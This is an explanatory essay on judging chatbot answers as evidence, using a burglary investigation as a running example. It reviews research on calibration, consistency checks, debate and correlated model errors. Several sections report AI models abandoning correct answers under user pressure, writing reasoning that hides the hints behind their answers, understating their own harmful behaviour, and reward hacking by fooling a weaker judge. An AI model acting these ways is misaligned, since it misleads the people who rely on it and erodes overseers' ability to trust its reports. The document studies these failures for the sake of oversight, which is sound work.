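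*A questioner who does not know the hoped-for answer* protects a human witness from hints in the questioner's voice and face as well as in the words. A model that works from text can receive hints only through the text, which makes them easier to remove. A colleague who hasn't heard the detective's theory could write the question, and a simple program could replace the five keyholders' names with letters throughout the file and shuffle the order in which they appear. If the model accuses a different keyholder when the letters change, the accusation did not come from the evidence. But the colleague's ignorance would help little if the detective had already chosen which statements to upload, so it is better to decide what goes in the file before anyone has a suspect, or to include everything.

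*Keeping the full prompt* matters even more for a model than recording an interview does for a witness. A video of the neighbour's interview shows what the officer asked, but nobody can return the neighbour to her state before the interview. The defence can ask a model the question again, changing one sentence at a time, if it has the complete prompt, the files, the settings and the same version of the model. The record would also reveal a leading request, such as an expert witness prompting a chatbot for a favourable conclusion. It has to include any instructions the user did not type, such as the developer's, because these can lead the model too.

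*Recording the first answer* remains good practice, although a model's first answer is only one sample from the answers it could give, not the first test of a memory as it would be for a witness. It is still better evidence than an answer given after an objection, because the model may then simply be agreeing with the user. If the detective ran the question six times, he should keep all six first answers.

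### Starting again

A witness can't unhear a leading question, so psychologists advise police to test her memory of a suspect only once. A model's user, however, can open a new conversation, where the earlier questions are no longer in the context. This is impossible with a human witness, so the single-test rule does not apply to a model in the same form. The user can repeat the question as often as he likes, although agreement among the answers is weaker evidence than it may seem.

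Asking a model to disregard earlier pressure works much less well than deleting that pressure from the conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer, then withdraw the claim or tell the model to ignore it. Across fourteen combinations of seven open models and two sets of questions, these retractions and instructions restored the model's original behaviour in only two or three. Deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all fourteen, but this was nearly guaranteed because little more than the original question remained. The more informative result is that, in the cases where Shnaidman removed the pressure gradually, behaviour returned to normal only when all of it was gone.

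Starting a new conversation does not help with every model. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models on commercial servers, which accepted false answers 87 times. When asked again, the models gave the correct answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. The two questions differed slightly in wording, but there is no sign here that starting again helped. An overseer still has reason to do it, since it takes almost no effort and nobody can tell in advance whether the model answering is one that benefits.

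In a fresh session, the model still has whatever slant its training gave it, and the developer's instructions still apply. If the detective uploads the same file and types the same leading question, he will be leading the model again. He may also accidentally bring back the old conversation by pasting in a summary the model wrote during it.

Some products automatically carry information from one chat to the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim and save it in a profile. A later chat then relies on the saved note without access to the original conversation. In *PersistBench* (2026), false beliefs stored in a profile swayed answers to factual questions even though the user applied no pressure in the current chat. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems and found up to 40% more sycophancy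 than when the earlier conversation was in the context. They mainly blame the way these systems condense a conversation, which can preserve the user's mistake and lose the correction. An overseer has to turn such memory off, or use an account without it, before treating a session as fresh.

Starting again also discards corrections the model was right to accept. Dutta and colleagues used software that, whenever a model changed its answer, asked the question again in fresh sessions and used the result. This removed the few false answers that had persisted, but when the user's correction was true, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none. The fresh sessions had no access to the evidence behind the correction.

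It is better to carry over the evidence without the argument. When Shnaidman kept the misleading conversation but added trustworthy evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. So if the alarm company finds an error in its log, the detective should put the corrected log into the new file without telling the model that its previous answer was wrong.

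## Experiments on models: confidence, consistency and accounts of their own reasoning

Suppose the detective follows the interview rules and asks a neutral question in a fresh conversation, and the chatbot still names the night manager. It says it is 95% confident, gives the same name when he asks again, and explains that it ruled out the cleaner because her account was consistent. Jurors similarly consider how sure a human witness is, whether her story stays the same, and whether she can explain how she knows. Researchers have tested how reliable each of these signs is in a model.

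### Measuring calibration

To measure a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, an overseer could give it 200 questions about closed case files and sort the answers by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 20 points |

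This model is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of answers, is (50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 20) / 200, or 12.5 points.

With this table, the overseer can correct for overconfidence by reading "95%" as 75%, as long as new questions resemble the ones she tested, but she can't correct for poor *discrimination*, which means that confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence had been 70% on every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 answers were right, but it wouldn't have helped her decide which answers to check. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

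### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A model can state its confidence in an answer, and this is the only measure most users see. Someone with access to the software can also read the probability the model assigned to the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two measures are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

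Small models state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to the same answers. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy and was 25 to 60 points above the probabilities. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was right 16% of the time. Its calibration error was 78 points for stated confidence and 50 for the probabilities, so the probabilities were better calibrated but still poor.

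According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with three to nine billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. They do this whether they are right or wrong, so a conversion table like the overseer's would be almost useless. The spread of the models' answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

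Some of the missing information exists inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the activity behind the confidence the models stated. Calibration improved when the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the internal estimate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recounts an earlier explanation, that stated percentages mostly imitate how people express confidence in the training text. Both explanations may be right.

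Probabilities are not always the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. Probabilities are also harder to use with models that reason before answering. Once the reasoning has settled on the night manager, the probability of the words "night manager" in the final answer may be close to 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was.

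Post-training can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions as 0.7 points before post-training and 7.4 points after. Yao and colleagues measured the lead that post-training gives to a model's preferred answer, and this lead is a likely reason for the increase in error. If post-training multiplies the lead without making the answer right much more often, the probabilities become too extreme.

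Developers can also train models to be better calibrated, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did with reasoning models. In a test that combined stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, retraining cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds. Questions about a burglary file are likely to be of another kind, so a developer's figure for trivia questions would overstate how well calibrated the chatbot is on them.

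The material in the prompt also affects confidence, and can raise it even as accuracy falls. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older OpenAI models questions with different kinds of supporting text. On arithmetic problems with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 74% and was right 8% of the time. When the researchers added a false explanation, its confidence rose to 93% and its accuracy fell to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly in the same test, to 88%, but only about one in six of its answers was right. Newer models do such problems far better, but the test shows why an overseer should measure calibration on files with and without false statements.

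### Confidence that does not add up

A simple check on a model's stated confidence is to ask about the alternatives too. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* gives the example of a model that knows nothing about an actor and gives a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, and the figures add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. The paper suggests that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about because the claim is in the question.

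The paper's remedy is to have the model propose rival answers, ask for its confidence in each separately, and divide each figure by the total. In the burglary, the detective could ask in five fresh conversations how likely it is that each keyholder did it. If the model gives the manager 80%, the cleaner 70%, the owner 50% and the other two 30% and 20%, the total is 250% and the manager's share is 80 / 250, or 32%. That is above the 20% expected by chance, but far below the 80% the detective would have seen by asking only about the manager.

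The full method also uses agreement among repeated answers. On two sets of short factual questions, it reduced calibration error by an average of about 8 points on one and 9 on the other, compared with the best alternative. The division works only if the list contains the right answer. If a sixth person had copied a key, all five shares would be too high.

### How people respond to a confident machine

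Experiments suggest that a model's confident style can mislead people even when the answer includes no percentage for its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence.

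Hedges can also help readers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from what they believed was an AI search engine. When its answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedges help most when the model uses them where it is likely to be wrong. If it hedges everywhere, readers may discount good and bad answers equally.

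Jurors usually hear about a machine's output from a human witness. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested this with 569 mock jurors, who read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. A firearms examiner declared a match, ruled out a match or called the comparison inconclusive. For some jurors, the examiner also reported a score between 0 and 1 from a bullet-matching algorithm, and one of the algorithm's developers explained how it worked. Some jurors also saw pictures.

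Of the jurors who read that the examiner had found a match between the bullets, 62% would have convicted, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after the examiner ruled out a match. Adding the algorithm made no detectable difference to how reliable, credible or scientific the evidence seemed. Jurors also did not appear to mistake the algorithm's score for the probability of guilt, which had been one of the researchers' worries.

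This doesn't show that jurors are unaffected by machine evidence. About 89% of them rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, so there was little room for the algorithm to raise it. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not test whom jurors would believe if the two disagreed. It also differed from a chatbot, which produces a fluent argument rather than a number for an expert to interpret. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest giving jurors more information about error rates in future experiments, so that they have some doubt that an algorithm could increase or reduce.

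Numbers may not help jurors as much as they should. Rogers and Vanderplas cite a 2018 study by Garrett and colleagues in which jurors read that a fingerprint's features were more probable if the defendant had left it than if someone else had. The stated likelihood ratio ranged from 10 to 100,000, but it did not significantly affect how likely jurors thought it was that the print was the defendant's. If a court admitted the chatbot's answer with a well-tested likelihood ratio, someone would still have to explain to jurors how the ratio changes the odds.

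### Asking the same question many times

Lawyers look for inconsistencies because a witness who invents a story may forget parts of it. Repeated questioning can expose invention in a model for a different reason. If training or the context strongly supports one answer, the model will usually give it. Otherwise, the model still has to produce something, which may differ on each run because of sampling.

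It is no use comparing the replies word by word, because "the night manager" and "whoever was running the late shift" may be the same accusation. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, dealt with this by grouping replies by meaning. They sampled several answers to each question and used a language model to check whether each answer implied the other. If both did, the two answers went into the same group. They then calculated how widely the replies were spread over the groups:

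entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies in each group. If all ten replies name the manager, the entropy is 0. If six name the manager, three the cleaner and one the owner, it is 0.90. If ten replies to a request for a supporting court case each name a different case, it is 2.30, and at least nine of the cases are probably invented or irrelevant. The measure's discrimination score averaged 79% over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 69% for a version that did not group replies by meaning.

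The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 70 are right, 20 are inventions that change from run to run, and 10 are stable errors. The overseer keeps only answers that stay the same, and 90% of the right answers and stable errors pass this test, compared with 10% of the inventions. She keeps 63 right answers, 2 inventions and 9 stable errors, which cuts the error rate from 30% to about 15%. Asking more times might remove the last two inventions, but it wouldn't remove the nine stable errors.

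Stable errors can come from a misconception common in the training text, a false statement in the file, or a leading question the detective repeats on every run. Setting the temperature to zero makes almost every error stable, so it would defeat the test. There is experimental evidence that extra samples add less and less. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* found that its own method with ten queries gave better calibration than agreement among a hundred samples.

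If the replies disagree, an overseer has good reason not to rely on any of them. If they agree, the model probably did not make up the answer on the spot, but she still doesn't know whether the answer is true. Ten matching replies do not count as ten witnesses, because they all come from the same training and the same file.

### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products let users read it. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the answer. If a model's reasoning were faithful, an overseer could read it to look for influences like the detective's suggestion or another officer's note.

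Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question on its own, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

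Young extended the test to twelve open models and 498 questions, always with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 90% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted it.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation 36% of the time. The detective's suggestion in the burglary case is much more like the professor's opinion than the answer key, so a model might well fail to mention it.

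These rates depend on the grading method. The 70% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models, gave 83%. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the two methods gave 68% and 99%. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an acknowledgment, since reasoning can mention a professor's view without revealing that the answer depends on it. Young's hints were also more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in the newer study. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

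The final answer shown to the user may leave out even more. In a rougher count of keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer may leave out the reasons without any attempt to hide them.

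Planted hints are a hard test because a model can use them without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. If the burglary file contains a note that reads "Suspect: night manager", the chatbot could take its answer from the note and then write a page of analysis that had no effect on its choice.

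### Changing the inside of a model

Hint experiments change the prompt and examine the reasoning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey changed the internal state of the company's Claude models while leaving the text alone, which is the kind of test Šekrst's conditions require.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) while it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its processing, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it processed the question and replied. To succeed, the model had to identify the concept, and it had to report the injection before writing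 the word for that concept.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so the result was not just a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and identified the concept. Added details, such as a model's claim that the thought felt "overly intense", may have been made up.

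Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had intended to. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model's report therefore depended on an internal state, and tampering with that state could make the report false.

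### What the injection experiments leave open

Later experiments have confirmed that some models can detect injections, but have cast doubt on how much introspection this involves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At its most sensitive layer, Qwen 3 235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened without identifying what, and then guesses. Under injection, Qwen also sometimes agreed with absurd claims, such as that it felt as though it had hands, though less often than it reported injected thoughts.

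Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even detect injections. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have been reacting to anything odd, whether in their activations or in the prompt. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly can be the first step of a real self-report. That is a fair point about what introspection is, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know what caused the anomaly.

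*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) suggests a further reason for caution. The researchers disturbed one of nine sentences inside the open model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. With the most favourable settings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, but its accuracy fell to 38% when they disturbed a different layer. A very simple classifier trained on the model's activations was right 99% of the time. The classifier did almost as well early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing, and beat chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing.

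Training also affects what a model will report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that weakening Gemma 3 27B's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection of injections from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Post-training may have taught the model to deny having internal states of any kind. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models' answer probabilities showed signs of an injection that the models denied in words. A model's statement that nothing influenced it is therefore weak evidence that nothing did, even if the model can sometimes detect an influence.

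### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Overseers are usually less interested in injected thoughts than in why a model gave an answer and whether it is worth asking the model at all. To test whether asking can help, Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same examples. The first model did better, which suggests that it had some information that its behaviour alone did not reveal, though it had trouble predicting longer outputs, such as stories.

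Other comparisons have found the opposite. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models and found that their judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models'. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to how they will behave. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall results mixed.

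The study closest to an overseer's problem, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), looked at odd behaviour in real conversations. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 replies, so the original names were causing most of the errors.

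Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved a lot, but a different model trained on the same behaviour predicted it just as well. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models just by reading the conversation. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak readers predict what the model would do, but their specific claims were often wrong and misled strong readers.

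### What a stated reason is worth

People also give mistaken reasons for what they do. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and were far more likely to choose the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often base their explanations on common beliefs about why anyone would act that way, so an observer would give much the same explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison between models suggests something similar.

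People also give mistaken reasons for what they do, but this similarity does not justify trusting models as much as people trust one another. People's mistakes are of familiar kinds, and their explanations often draw on memories that an observer lacks. An overseer has less idea which parts of a model's explanation to believe.

The overseer can still learn from what the reasoning leaves out if she knows how often it mentions such influences. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an officer's note determined the chatbot's answer, and that the reasoning mentions the note 70% of the time when it did and never when it did not. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, that chance falls to 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. If she can see only the final answer, and it would mention the note 29% of the time when the note determined it, the absence of a mention lowers the chance only to about 42%. If the reasoning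 does mention relying on the note, she should take that seriously and run the question again without the note.

The detective can test a stated reason in the same way, by changing the evidence it cites. The chatbot's stated reason for ruling out the cleaner was that her account was consistent. The detective could add an obvious contradiction to the cleaner's statement in a copy of the file, change nothing else, and ask the chatbot the same question thirty times with each version. If it accuses the cleaner no more often with the altered file than with the original, her consistency probably had little to do with the answer. If it accuses her in most replies with the altered file, the stated reason was probably accurate. It may still be a bad reason, because a burglar with time to prepare can also tell a consistent story.

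## Experiments on models: cross-examination, corroboration and rewards for honesty

Changing the cleaner's statement tests one reason the chatbot gave, whereas cross-examination can test a whole story. A lawyer asks the neighbour about minor details, such as which way the back door opens and whom she phoned afterwards. If she made the story up, she has to make up these details too, and they may contradict one another or a record the lawyer already has.

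### One model questions another

A chatbot has no memory of an event as a witness does, but a false answer can still conflict with other answers it would give. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used such conflicts to test claims in *LM vs LM*. One model, the examiner, questions another about a claim the other model has made, sometimes over several rounds, and then judges whether the claim is correct. In one exchange, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the same model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

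Cohen and colleagues tried this on four sets of factual questions. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner rejected 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. When they simply asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, it expressed doubt about only 18% to 36% of its false claims.

On the hardest set, ChatGPT was right 46% of the time. Of 1,000 such answers, about 544 would be wrong, and the examination would reject about 457 of those along with 68 correct ones. Of the 475 remaining answers, 87 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 54% to 18%. That is a large improvement, but newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the rates would have to be measured again for them.

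The method fails when a model's errors are consistent with each other. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model being questioned had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six), then repeated the number when the examiner asked and added that three edges meet at each corner. If the chatbot in the burglary has misread the rota, its other answers will probably be consistent with the misreading. A lawyer gets around this problem by using facts from outside the witness's story, and an overseer can do the same by giving the examiner the rota.

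### Exposure or capitulation

Yao and colleagues found that questioning can also make a model retract a correct answer. A retraction is evidence of error only if the model retracts false answers more often than true ones. Suppose that a model under pressure retracts 60% of its false answers and 50% of its true ones. The ratio is 1.2, so a retraction is almost no evidence of error. In Cohen and colleagues' hardest test, the questioning did expose errors, as the examiner rejected 84% of false claims and about 15% of true ones, a ratio of 5.6.

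Much of the difference probably arose because the examiner asked for facts instead of objecting, and because the verdict depended on whether the answers were consistent with the claim, not on whether the other model backed down. The Advisory Committee's remark that nobody can cross-examine an AI process therefore goes too far. But courts let lawyers ask leading questions in cross-examination, and a lawyer who asked a chatbot such questions would mainly learn how easily it gives in.

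Lawyers also ask witnesses about their own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. The correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour was only 0.04, and the answers understated harmful behaviour. When the question was about AI assistants in general, most of the understatement disappeared and the correlation rose to 0.16, so the little that the models got right was probably general knowledge about AI. A lawyer who wants to know whether a chatbot goes along with leading questions should test it with some rather than ask it.

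### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed using *debate* to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Like the two sides in a trial, two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. The hope is that a debater can point out a flaw in a false argument that the judge would have missed. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

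In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

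This result is encouraging but modest. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and the people who read debates started lower than those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%.

Models gained less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their answers. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a lone judge who was right gave up the answer more often than a lone judge who was wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened on diverse panels.

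A detective who asks one chatbot for its opinion is relying on consultancy, which is riskier than debate because the outcome depends on whether that one adviser is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid and climate, a correct consultant raised model judges' accuracy and an incorrect one lowered it sharply. Debate helped less than a correct consultant but did less harm than an incorrect one.

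In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They used programming problems and logic puzzles with answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge's accuracy by giving equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

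Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two combinations where it failed, the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic, and merely summarised the critic's objection, treating it as what the paper calls "testimony". Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. Still, a juror who hears two experts disagree and can't check either is in much the same position as the judges in the failed cases.

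Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit to the critic's opening statement. The detective could therefore skip those rounds, give a second model the file and the accusation, ask it for the strongest evidence against the accusation with page references, and look up every page. Elasky and colleagues note that debate worked best in earlier experiments when the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen. Debate would help jurors who can't read forty witness statements in the same way.

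Debate can also be part of a model's training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to fool the judge. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained with an answer key.

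In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whatever the quality of the solution. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though Kenton and colleagues accept that the limits also prevent the critic from explaining complicated faults. Courts limit the length of written arguments too, but a judge who has trouble following one can ask for more.

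### Whether a second model corroborates the first

The detective could ask a second model the same question instead of having it argue. If the second model also names the night manager, the accusation seems to have a second source. How much this strengthens the accusation depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A more accurate second model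 may therefore provide less independent corroboration.

This affects the burglary calculation, where a second, independent source raised the probability of guilt from 69% to about 95%. Suppose that each model again accuses the manager in 90% of cases where he is guilty and 10% where he is innocent, but that their errors have a correlation of 0.4:

both accuse him if innocent: 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6%

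both accuse him if guilty: 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 84.6%

The likelihood ratio is then about 18 instead of 81, and the probability of guilt is only 82%.

### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a formula for larger groups. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent sources is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from averaging. The average of *n* independent errors has a variance (a measure of spread) *n* times smaller than a single error's. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because shared errors don't cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance.

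Ten answers count as ten if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.6, they count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more answers then helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated a figure for people from the same data. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model configurations to check product descriptions. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked one model the same question ten times. Where a source gives only the effective number, the table shows the correlation the formula implies.

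| Sources | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 developers (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| 21 model configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| 10 answers from one model (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*) | 0.50–0.88 | 1.1–1.8 |
| 10 people (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |

On one of Kohli's sets of 1,000 questions, all nine models agreed on 319, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of the majority of 100 people, and some questions were open to argument. But the effective number was also about 2 on a different test, where models chose the better of two responses and the right choice was known.

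It is unclear how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. The best approach is to measure which models make different mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate but less redundant models, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

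The effective number also depends on what the researchers measure. Li and colleagues' 32 models count as about two votes on whether an answer is right, but as 2.3 to 3.8 people when the aim is to reproduce how human opinion divides on a question. None of these figures comes from burglary files, so the detective can't assume that a value of *r* from the table applies to his.

### Witnesses who have talked, and records that have not

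Police keep witnesses apart so that one doesn't adopt the other's mistakes. Two models can share mistakes without communicating, because they were trained on much of the same text, and no interview procedure can undo that. In the burglary, they would also have been given the same file.

Shared mistakes can reveal a common origin. If two witnesses report the same wrong digit in a number plate, a lawyer will suspect they have talked. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

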